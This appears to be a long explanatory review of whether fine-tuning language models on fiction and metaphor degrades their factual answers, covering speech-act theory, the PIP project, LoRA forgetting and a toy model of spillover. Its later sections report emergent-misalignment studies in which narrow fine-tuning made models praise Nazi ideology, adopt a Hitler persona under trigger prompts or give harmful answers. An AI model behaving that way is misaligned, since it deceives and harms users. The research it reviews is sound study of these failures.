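# Training language models to favour fiction and metaphor, and its effect on their factual answers

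## What separates fiction from error in a model's answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by predicting it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers mostly use it to make a model more helpful or accurate, but some have used it to make a model prefer fiction, metaphor and open speculation to literal answers, for interactive storytelling, brainstorming or art. Non-literal output is text of this sort, which nobody offers as a literal statement of fact.

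People will also ask plain factual questions of a model trained to favour fiction and metaphor. The training might not affect its answers to those questions, or it might make more of them false or evasive, an effect called factual spillover. Few researchers have tested for this directly, and most of the evidence comes from related experiments on style, poetry, role-play and invented facts. Interpreting that evidence requires care about what counts as an error, because a sentence that would be wrong in an encyclopedia can be fine in a story.

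### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it the opening of a document from a very large collection, and the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it could produce next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this task demands a lot of the model. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs a way of multiplying, and to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it needs some account of what each of them knows and wants. The model that results from this first stage is called a base model.

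Much of the text that language models learn from is fiction. According to Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), the first GPT model, from 2018, was trained on about seven thousand novels. They also cite the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. So a base model can already continue either a fairy tale or an encyclopedia entry, but it does not consistently write one or the other when somebody asks it a question.

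The model learns this habit in post-training, when developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights until the assistant's replies are closer to what they want. The result is a post-trained model, the kind most people use in a chatbot. Developers mainly use two methods to do this.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce target answers that the developer supplies. Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025), in *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, for instance, paired a request to describe the taste of a supernova with a target that likens it to "the edge of eternity". For a prompt x and a target answer made up of the fragments y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, SFT lowers this quantity:

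−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here p is the probability the model gives to each fragment, given everything before it. The quantity falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The formula has no term for truth, so a correct date, a wrong date and a line of verse all enter it in the same way, as fragments to make more likely.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human ratings, another model or an automatic check, and accuracy affects it only if the scorer checks for accuracy. Whichever training method a developer uses, it changes the model's weights, and the model uses those same weights for every later request, whether the user asks for a poem or the boiling point of a liquid.

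### One sentence, several uses

Whether the supernova line, shortened here to "a supernova tastes of the edge of eternity," is a mistake depends on what the speaker is doing with it. The standard account of how these uses differ is about fifty years old.

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a news report from the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a young lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in 1916. Nearly every word in both passages has its literal meaning. The reporter, however, is making an assertion, which commits her to the truth of what she writes and to believing it. She must also be able to give evidence for it, and it must not already be obvious to everyone concerned. If she breaks one of these rules, readers can fairly call her mistaken, careless or dishonest. The rules don't apply to Murdoch, so she has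 made no error if the lieutenant never existed.

Searle argues that the novelist pretends to assert. The pretence is harmless, like impersonating a president in charades, and it works because author and reader share conventions that suspend the usual rules of assertion. A liar has no such conventions to rely on, so he is still bound by those rules and breaks the one that requires sincerity. Searle rejected the rival idea that storytelling is a speech act of its own, arguing that words in stories would then need a second set of meanings. Some philosophers still defend that idea, but the dispute matters little here because on both views the novelist has asserted nothing about a real lieutenant.

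Searle distinguished metaphor from fiction. He classed the metaphor "Hegel is a dead horse on the philosophical market" as "serious but nonliteral", and the opening of a fairy tale as "literal but not serious". (His "nonliteral" is narrower than the "non-literal output" of training research, which also includes fiction and speculation.) Because the metaphor is serious, it can be wrong in a way that a fairy tale cannot. Evidence that philosophers were avidly reading Hegel would refute it.

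The supernova line can be used in each of these ways, and in two others. When a mythical creature that can taste colours says it in a story, the line is fiction, and nobody has made an error if supernovae have no taste. When an astronomer ends a public lecture with it, meaning that the explosion scatters the material of future stars over a span of time no human can picture, the line is a metaphor. She is making a claim about astronomy, not about how supernovae taste.

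Suppose next that a child asks what the gas might taste of, if a tongue could survive it, and a parent answers with the same words but puts "perhaps" in front. The parent is speculating, and so is committed only to the answer being possible. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) therefore warn evaluators not to merge "X is true" with "X is likely true". They hold that the hedged claim can be checked only if it gives a definite figure, such as a 70 per cent chance.

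In language models, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. For example, a student asks a chatbot what flavours astronomers have detected in the remains of supernovae, and the chatbot answers with a line about eternity as though it were a finding. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual meaning of the term as plausible but nonfactual content, and adds that the model often gives no sign of having made it up. The same line spoken by a creature in a story would be fiction, because the story shows the reader that it is invented.

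Lying also requires a speaker who believes the statement is false and wants the hearer to accept it. A sweet-maker who prints the fairy tale's exact words on a packet as a laboratory result, knowing that nobody has measured any such flavour, is lying.

### When the speaker is a model

Searle concluded that the author's intentions determine whether a text is fiction, and that no property of its grammar or meaning marks it as such. This raises two difficulties for language models. First, SFT works on text, and a fictional target looks like any other unless the prompt or surrounding material signals that it is fiction. Second, it is far from clear whether a model has the required kind of intentions, or can assert anything at all.

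Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that present systems cannot make assertions. To assert, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first condition. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) treats the question as harder, with serious considerations on both sides. If fine-tuning for correctness can give a model's sentences the function of describing the world, as Butlin and Viebahn allow, then fine-tuning for fiction presumably gives them some other function, and a user who asks a factual question may not know that this has happened.

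We can judge a model's answer without settling the philosophy, by using the conventions of the conversation in place of the missing intention. OpenAI and Anthropic already write their rules this way. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, asks for evidence from reliable sources in reply to factual questions, but asks the assistant to join in role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so a model that plays a role on request is not lying. Likewise, if a user asks what a tarot card means, the model may explain the card within the practice of tarot without discussing whether tarot works, partly because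 the user can still ask that directly. Both documents describe intended behaviour and are not evidence of what models do. But the tarot case shows that spillover from fiction into factual answers would do harm when the user stops asking about the practice and asks directly whether tarot works.

Searle's test for such cases was to ask what would count as a mistake. If Conan Doyle sends Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, even though Holmes never existed. Stories are full of real places and facts, and an author can get them wrong. A model trained on fiction therefore learns from a mix of true and invented statements.

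Liu and colleagues make the test more exact. They ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference world (whatever determines what is true for the task), the part of it the model could see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in that world. In their opening example, which also concerns Holmes, a model reads a passage that gives his address as 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where he lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it right. In a second example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has a document that identifies Freedonia as an invented country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film. The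 model names a capital anyway and puts it on the east coast. This is a hallucination under the rules of the task, but the same reply would be acceptable if the user had asked for a sequel to the film.

Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" in two senses. Their formal definition covers any false claim in the output, but elsewhere they reserve the word for errors that stem from a wrong internal picture of the world, excluding cases where training has taught a model to sound confident regardless. A model trained on fiction could meet the first definition but not the second if it has an accurate internal picture of supernovae but answers a question about them with a fable. It is simpler to use the word for any false or unsupported statement presented as fact, whatever the cause, and to treat the accuracy of the model's internal picture as a separate question.

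### Four possible results

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on fiction and metaphor, and a user who wants a plain fact asks it, "What is a supernova?" The correct answer is the explosion of a star. Training could have left the model in any of four conditions.

| Result of the training | Example answer |
|---|---|
| The habit appears only when a user asks for fiction | "A supernova is the explosion of a star." |
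| The style leaks, but the facts stay right | "A supernova is a star's last and loudest song, the explosion that ends its life." |
| Factual answers become wrong | "A supernova is a newborn star's first cry, when the dark grows tired of waiting." |
| The model's internal representation of what is true changes | "A supernova is the birth of a star." |

A developer of a storytelling model would hope that it answers factual questions plainly and returns to its surreal voice as soon as the user asks for a story. One plain reply does not show that it will do this reliably, since the surreal voice might still appear with a different question or later in a long conversation.

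A model that describes stars as singing when nobody asked for metaphor shows style leakage, the spread of a trained style to settings where it wasn't requested. The metaphor may irritate the user, but the answer can still convey the right fact. A careless grader could mark it false because stars do not sing. Liu and colleagues note that any test of free-form answers depends on first deciding which claims an answer contains, and with figurative answers that decision can determine the score.

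Describing a supernova as a newborn star's cry is factual spillover, because the user asked sincerely and got a falsehood. An evasive reply, such as "a supernova is whatever the night remembers", would also be spillover, because it doesn't answer the question.

The last answer is false too, and its wording doesn't show that it has a different cause. Researchers can tell the difference by asking other questions. If the model has only picked up a habit of answering in fables, it may still mark "in a supernova, a star explodes" as true in a quiz and reason correctly about what the explosion leaves behind. If its internal representation has changed, it should also get the quiz wrong, and its other answers should be consistent with the error. For example, it would answer "no" if asked whether the star existed a year earlier. Researchers can also use a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads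 from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

Liu and colleagues observe that a model with an excellent internal picture of the facts may still hallucinate by overstating what it can know, while one with a flawed picture may avoid hallucination by declining to answer. A count of false answers therefore cannot show by itself whether the model's picture of the facts has changed. If the correct fact is still in the model, a developer may be able to recover it by instructing the model to answer plainly and literally, but if training has replaced the fact, the model will still give the wrong answer.

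## How is a model trained to prefer fictional and metaphorical answers?

The line about the taste of a supernova comes from PIP, a project that set out to make a model hallucinate more. PIP uses the model's inventions as raw material, while most developers treat them as faults to remove. Pilcher and Tütüncü presented the project at a conference on human-computer interaction in April 2025. They named it after Pip, the cabin boy in *Moby-Dick* who goes mad at sea and, in their reading, gains insight from his madness.

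### How PIP works

Pilcher and Tütüncü fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, on PIP-One, a machine-generated dataset of 5,000 pairs of prompts and target answers. The model has about a billion weights, which is very small for a chatbot. One prompt in the paper asks the model to imagine a cosmic symphony as a song sung by stars and to describe its melody. The target answer begins, "The melody is a silken thread of light".

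The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training update. PIP's was 0.00001 (1e-5), which is low for this kind of training. The weights changed once for every eight examples, so one pass through the data on a single processor would take 625 updates. The paper doesn't give the number of passes, so it's impossible to tell from these settings alone how strongly the training affected the model.

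PIP also relies on what the paper calls prompt-level control, in which the wording of the prompt helps determine when the model gives surreal answers. The aim is a model that treats non-literal answers as desirable "under certain circumstances" and otherwise keeps its general abilities. The paper doesn't print the control prompts, which is a serious gap because an ordinary assistant will also write surreal prose when prompted to. Unless somebody runs the original Llama model with the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of PIP's behaviour comes from the fine-tuning.

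### What the training data contain

Pilcher posted the data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, under the username krispyATL. The public version is cruder than the examples in the paper. All hundred rows in the preview of krispyATL's *pip one* follow one template. A typical prompt is an instruction to "Explain scientific phenomena from the perspective of a dream architect" using the phrase "a dance of opposites". The target answer, "A a cosmic equation emerges: A reflection in an eternal eye" [sic], contains no equation and does not explain any scientific phenomenon.

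The targets in the preview combine about twenty kinds of object, such as a haiku, a mantra or a lucid dream, with about twenty stock phrases, which allows roughly 400 different answers. If the other rows follow the same pattern, each answer occurs about a dozen times in the dataset, after prompts that have little to do with it. krispyATL's file list for *pip-one* gives the file's size as 2.1 megabytes, or about 420 characters a row including labels and formatting. That leaves little room for longer answers, which suggests that the other rows do follow the pattern. Neither of the two examples printed in the paper appears in the preview.

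A model can therefore imitate much of this dataset by learning a template and a list of phrases, without getting any better at metaphor. It can also learn little from the data about when to be literal. None of the prompts in the preview is a plain factual question, though many begin with verbs common in factual requests, such as "explain", "describe" and "analyze", and mention biological evolution or ancient civilizations. Only the unusual viewpoint and the borrowed phrase distinguish these prompts from ordinary requests, and the preview has no example that lacks those cues and has a literal answer as its target.

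### The case for consensual illusion

Pilcher and Tütüncü defend PIP by comparing it to stage magic. People who go to a magic show agree to be fooled, and theatre audiences accept an invented world. Pilcher and Tütüncü argue that a model's inventions can be legitimate on the same terms, and call them "consensual lies". In Searle's vocabulary, they would be pretences rather than lies, because both sides know the rules.

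Consent depends on the user knowing what kind of answer to expect. The paper therefore excludes PIP from law and medicine and asks designers to label creative output clearly. It also says that getting people used to illusions in one setting might weaken their trust in other settings. To address this, it proposes an Imaginative Mode for creative illusions and a Factual Mode for precise, verifiable answers, with a control that lets the user switch between them. This control was still in development when the paper appeared.

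This defence fits poorly with Pilcher and Tütüncü's remark that they cannot rule out a hallucination turning out, on rare occasions, to be a fact nobody had recognised. A user who searches PIP's answers for such facts is no longer treating them as a performance.

The paper also doesn't specify how Factual Mode would work. If it sent questions to the original Llama model, PIP's training could not affect the answers. If it sent them to the fine-tuned model with an instruction to be accurate, any spillover into factual answers might remain, and the label would still encourage users to trust them.

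The consent argument is strongest for the mixed-reality version of PIP, which runs on a Meta Quest 3 headset. The user speaks, software transcribes the speech, and PIP writes a surreal reply. A second language model converts the reply into a list of objects, materials, colours and movements, which another program uses to build three-dimensional shapes. The user hears the reply while the shapes appear to float in the real room, and can move them by hand. Few people would mistake this for a source of facts. PIP also has a text interface on the web, where users have fewer reminders that the answers are invented.

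Ten early users tried PIP in storytelling and mixed-reality tasks. Some found it "unsettling in a generative way" and said its odd replies made them rethink their ideas. One compared it to "talking to a poet who sometimes speaks in riddles". The sessions suggest that some people enjoy working with the system, but they were informal and had no quantitative analysis, and Pilcher and Tütüncü present them as preliminary.

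The sessions did not test PIP's factual accuracy, and the paper includes no factual benchmark. The paper also has no control model, such as the same Llama model fine-tuned in the same way on 5,000 plain answers. A model this small makes many factual errors before any such training, so a list of PIP's mistakes would not show that the training caused them. No evaluation appeared on Hugging Face in the months after the data was uploaded. In spring 2025 the dataset's page had one data file and an almost empty description, and Pilcher's profile listed one PIP model and five datasets, with no test results.

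### Does LoRA leave the core of the model intact?

Pilcher and Tütüncü give a reason to expect little damage. They say their training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), ensures that "the core of the model remains intact". LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them.

A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W₀, LoRA uses

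W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The number r, called the rank, is small. PIP's model has matrices with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights each. The paper doesn't give PIP's rank, but with a rank of 16, B and A would together hold 65,536 numbers, less than 2 per cent as many. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B.

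The claim is correct about the stored weights. W₀ never changes, and a developer who removes BA gets the original model back exactly. But a user who talks to PIP is using W₀ and BA together. At each adapted matrix, the model represents the text it is processing as a list of numbers, x, and computes

W₀x + BAx

The first term is the original calculation, and the second is the effect of the new training. The model adds BAx whatever kind of answer the user wants. The result goes on to later layers, so even their frozen matrices work on altered input.

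The addition could still be negligible for some questions. A responds to only r patterns in x, so the addition is zero for an input that contains none of them. If training found patterns that occur only in requests for surreal writing, factual questions would be unaffected. But the training objective does not reward finding such patterns, because it measures only how well the model reproduces the targets. PIP-One's preview contains no factual questions on which a changed answer would be penalised.

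Experiments on other kinds of training show that LoRA can affect abilities it was not meant to change. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained a three-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and the meaning of pronouns. The model averaged 60.9 per cent on these questions with ordinary LoRA, and 64.9 per cent with an added penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for answering them. Its mathematics score was almost the same with the penalty (24.0 per cent, against 24.8 with ordinary LoRA), so at least four points of the loss under ordinary LoRA were avoidable.

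An even smaller update can have wide effects. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used a rank of 1, the lowest possible, to teach an eight-billion-weight Llama model ten facts that it had got wrong. The team sorted about 21,000 test questions by whether the model answered them correctly always, sometimes or never. After the training, more than ten times as many questions had moved towards "never" as towards "always". In further runs with up to 3,000 new facts, scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, fell as the number of facts grew. The learning rate was a hundred times PIP's, although training on ten facts took only about ten updates, compared with hundreds for PIP. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to PIP's effects, but the result shows that a low-rank update can still damage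 a model's factual answers.

Some evidence also favours LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment with BERT, an older and much smaller model that classifies text. After training on a series of tasks, BERT lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks when all its weights could change, but only 0.6 points with LoRA. Final accuracy across the tasks was also lower with LoRA (59.5 per cent, against 64.5), so the model may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. Sliwa and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar pattern, and a study in which LoRA's advantage depended on the training settings.

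None of these experiments used fiction or metaphor as training data. Together they suggest that LoRA lowers the risk to a model's other answers but does not remove it. PIP's low learning rate is another reason to expect a modest effect, but only a test on factual questions could show that the model still answers them as accurately as before.

### Starting from a base model

PIP adds a preference for fiction to a model that already works as an assistant. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, argue against starting from such a model. Assistant training teaches a model to be truthful, answer directly and clear up ambiguity, whereas a novelist has to invent events, let characters lie and delay explanations. If the assistant's habits are too strong, the story can turn into commentary on itself. The team, from the company Pageshift Entertainment,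 chose a base model, Ministral 3 14B Base, so that their training would have fewer such habits to overwrite.

The training data came from about 6,000 public-domain books in Project Gutenberg, an online library. Other language models summarised each book by scene, by chapter and as a whole, then wrote a prompt that the book could have been a response to. Given this prompt, the model learned to produce an overall plan, then chapter plans, and finally the human author's text. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as in PIP, but the targets are whole novels instead of one-line images.

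Zierstek and colleagues compared first chapters written by their book model with those of two leading assistants, using seven criteria drawn from narrative theory. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Claude did better at making the opening situation clear and keeping the viewpoint under control. The book model left an important mystery open at the end of the chapter 32.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 8 per cent for each assistant. These results fit the argument that assistants explain too much. They do not show how much starting from a base model helped, because the book model also had different training data.

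The team had trained the model only on plans and books, so they were surprised that it still solved roughly half the problems in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic word problems, when the prompt used an instruction format. They suspect that the base model had already seen text resembling instructions and answers. The result shows that a model can keep some arithmetic ability after extensive training on fiction. It doesn't show how much ability the model lost, because there is no score from before the training. Solving word problems is also a different skill from recalling facts.

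The team also found that when a prompt asked for historical fiction, the model sometimes inserted real historical figures who added nothing to the story. This is the reverse of factual spillover, because real-world material enters the fiction. Zierstek and colleagues suggest that this habit too is left over from instruction-like data, but they have not tested the idea. Old historical novels include many real people, so the model could equally have learned the habit from its new training data.

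The two designs also expose users to different risks. The book model turns a single request into plans and chapters in a fixed order, with no conversation, so people have little reason to ask it for facts. PIP answers in conversation, so a user can ask it for a dream and then ask it a question about medicine.

### Rewarding good writing instead of copying it

Both projects train by imitation. A developer can also use RL, with a reward for good writing. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a supernova. The model writes four drafts, and a scorer gives them 2, 3, 5 and 8 points, for an average of 4.5. Training then makes the two drafts above the average more probable, with the larger push for the one that scored 8, and makes the other two less probable. In simplified form, the two methods try to increase these quantities:

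Imitation: log p(y* | x)

RL: (R(y) − average R) × log p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y* is the developer's target answer, y is a draft by the model, and R is the reward.

A model trained by imitation learns everything in the target text, including unintended features. A model trained on PIP-One, for example, learns the mistaken "A a" along with the imagery. RL has no target to copy, so a feature of the writing becomes more common only if it tends to occur with higher scores. If the scorer rewards only vivid prose, and inventions make the prose more vivid, training will favour inventions. The developer can change this by subtracting points for false statements in answers to factual questions, provided the training prompts include such questions.

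Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The penalty usually applies to the model's answers to the training prompts, so if those prompts are all requests for stories, it does not directly protect factual answers.

RL also depends on a scorer that can recognise good writing. Zierstek and colleagues consider language models too unreliable for that judgement. In their evaluation, they used models only to extract information from the chapters, then applied fixed rules to that information. If they are right, a model trained on another model's scores may learn to produce writing that scores well but isn't good.

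Imitation can train a model on a sentence it would almost never have written by itself, while RL can reward only drafts the model produces. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) calls it an open question whether RL adds information to a model or mainly changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce. If RL mainly changes how often answers appear, a model rewarded for surreal prose may give the plain answer about supernovae less often but still be able to produce it.

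## Why might the habit spread to factual answers, and why might it not?

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training it on fiction could also change its factual answers. Whether it does depends on what the model learns from the examples. It might learn to write fiction only when a user asks for it, or in reply to any prompt. If the dataset contains only creative prompts, both behaviours fit it equally well.

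### A toy model of the leak

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how the wider habit can develop. It is only an illustration, and its figures describe no real system. Let x be 1 when a prompt asks for creative writing and 0 when it asks for a fact, and let the chance of a fictional answer be

p = σ(a + bx)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, large positive numbers become nearly 100 per cent, and large negative numbers become nearly zero. The number a affects every prompt, while b affects only creative ones. Suppose a = −4 and b = 4 before training. The model then gives fictional answers to 50 per cent of creative prompts and 1.8 per cent of factual ones.

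A developer now trains the model only on creative prompts with fictional answers. SFT lowers −log p, and for these prompts p is σ(a + b). The slope of −log p is −(1 − p) with respect to both a and b, because the formula contains only their sum. Every update therefore raises both numbers by the same amount. Once each has risen by 2, the model answers 98.2 per cent of creative prompts with fiction, as the developer wanted. It also answers 11.9 per cent of factual prompts with fiction, although the training included no factual prompts.

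Training on literal answers to factual prompts corrects this. The loss on each such example is −log(1 − σ(a)), which does not contain b. Its slope with respect to a is σ(a), so each example lowers a and leaves b unchanged. If the developer continues training on an equal mix of the two kinds of example, a falls back to −4 while b rises to about 8.

| Stage of training | a | b | Fiction on creative prompts (x = 1) | Fiction on borderline prompts (x = 0.5) | Fiction on factual prompts (x = 0) |
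|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4 | 4 | 50% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| After creative prompts only | −2 | 6 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| After literal answers are added | −4 | 8 | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |

The borderline column is included because some real prompts ask for both facts and fiction, such as "Explain evolution as if it were a bedtime story". In the toy model, literal examples return the rate of fictional answers to plain questions to its starting level, but borderline prompts still get fiction four times as often as before. Even when literal examples are mixed in from the start, fictional answers to factual prompts peak at a little over 5 per cent before they decline, because the creative examples at first push *a* up harder than the literal ones push it down.

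The equal split between a and b comes from giving creative prompts the value x = 1. If the model had a much stronger internal signal that a prompt was creative, say x = 3, then b would account for nine-tenths of the gain on creative prompts. The same gain would then raise the rate of fictional answers to factual prompts only from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent. So the toy model predicts serious spillover when the signal separating the two kinds of prompt is very weak, and very little when it is strong.

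Real fine-tuning can produce something like the shared term a. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can amount to adding the same set of numbers to a model's internal activity for every input.

### Can a model tell stories from facts?

The wording of a text usually shows whether it is fiction, although Searle held that no property of the wording makes it fiction. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) reports that classifiers separating fiction from non-fiction scored 0.99 on fan fiction and folk tales, and 0.89 on historical fiction, the hardest kind. The score reflects both missed stories and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither. A language model is likely to learn the same cues, because they help it predict the next word.

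Developers have also trained language models on both fiction and factual text from the beginning. Roland and So recount that Google trained BERT on English Wikipedia and the same novels as the first GPT model. If fiction in the training data were enough to make a model answer factual questions with fables, the problem would have appeared long before anyone built PIP.

However, a model can recognise that something is fictional without using that information in its answers. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, with an extra option for "the concept does not exist". The models chose that option much less often than they recognised the concepts as invented when shown a paragraph about them and asked directly whether they were real. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

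### How narrow training can change broad behaviour

Experiments with harmful data show something the toy model doesn't, that a few thousand examples on one subject can change a large model's answers on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful, including praise for Nazi ideology, while the original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model also scored worse on TruthfulQA, so the effect reached factual questions.

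Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Marks and colleagues explain it by the character the model imitates. A base model can continue the words of many characters, and assistant training makes one of them the default. Each further training example then acts as evidence about what that character is like. Someone who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable in every conversation.

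On this account, the effect of training on fiction depends on what kind of character would plausibly write the training answers. A storyteller who makes up a dream on request may still be reliable about medicine. But many of PIP-One's prompts ask for an explanation, and the target answers don't give one. Those answers could come from a poet who is playing along, or from someone who never gives a straight answer. If training favours the second character, answers to plain questions will get worse too. The character needn't be malicious. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a "propensity to hallucinate" encoded in models' internal activity, alongside traits such as evil and sycophancy. The same work found that training data could strengthen this propensity.

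*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such a representation causes the harmful behaviour. Nadaf compared the internal activity of a model with 14 billion weights when the same text came from a reckless speaker and from a careful one, and found a small part of that activity that tracked the difference. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers broadly harmful. Blocking this part during training reduced the figure to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the figure to as much as 45.4 per cent. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it didn't separate learning the advice from becoming broadly harmful.

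Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning on harmful data changes a model's character. They fine-tuned six models on four kinds of harmful data, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation lay from the average for the training prompts. Prompts further from that average tended to get less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Merely instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

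The two accounts predict different results for a model like PIP. If its default character has become evasive, it should give evasive answers even to "At what temperature does water boil?" If the effect depends on how closely a question resembles the training data, the model should rarely evade that question. It should be more likely to evade "Describe the evolution of whales", which resembles the creative prompts. A test that contains only short quiz questions could miss this evasiveness.

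The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, emergent misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents, including stories about villains, did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but machine-written prompts and answers based on the same content did. If fiction behaves similarly, PIP's short exchanges are more likely to affect an assistant's answers than the whole novels that Zierstek and colleagues used.

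Even small features of the data can change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after a few good examples. Much of the recovery depended on the length of the answers, and the models recovered less easily once the researchers had evened out the lengths. PIP's targets are very short, so researchers who compared a model trained on them with one trained on long factual answers could confuse the effect of fiction with the effect of brevity.

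### Does asking for fiction make it safe?

Harmful advice betrays a user who wanted help, while a story gives the user what they asked for. Betley and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training models on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

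In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method and tested it on a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model also used Spanish and capitals when answering other prompts. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole.

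The toy model behaves in the same way. Its push on a and b is 1 − p, so an example with p at 50 per cent pushes 28 times as hard as one with p at 98.2 per cent. A capable assistant that already writes surreal prose on request should therefore need only small changes. Training requires larger changes when the model rarely produces the target text or when the dataset's answers hardly fit their prompts.

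However, training on flawed code can still lead to harmful answers on other topics even when users asked for the code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested models trained on such requests. GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were harmful when the prompt said, as in training, that the user was preparing class materials. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. The request did not help in Nadaf's smaller model, which gave harmful answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on code that users had asked for, and 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the same code without the request.

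In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most of the trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler. With the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", they did so at substantial rates, though these varied greatly between training runs. All these tests used the unusual answer format from training, and a different training instruction left far fewer prompts that triggered the behaviour. Still, a model may respond to an instruction's resemblance to the training prompt instead of its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this with evidence that prompts that brought back more of a suppressed behaviour produced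 internal activity closer to that of the training prompt. In principle, an instruction to avoid fiction and metaphor could likewise trigger them in a model trained to produce them.

Contrasting examples have a similar limit. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, and its TruthfulQA score did not fall. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The last row of the toy table shows the same pattern, with the problem appearing on borderline questions but not on plain ones.

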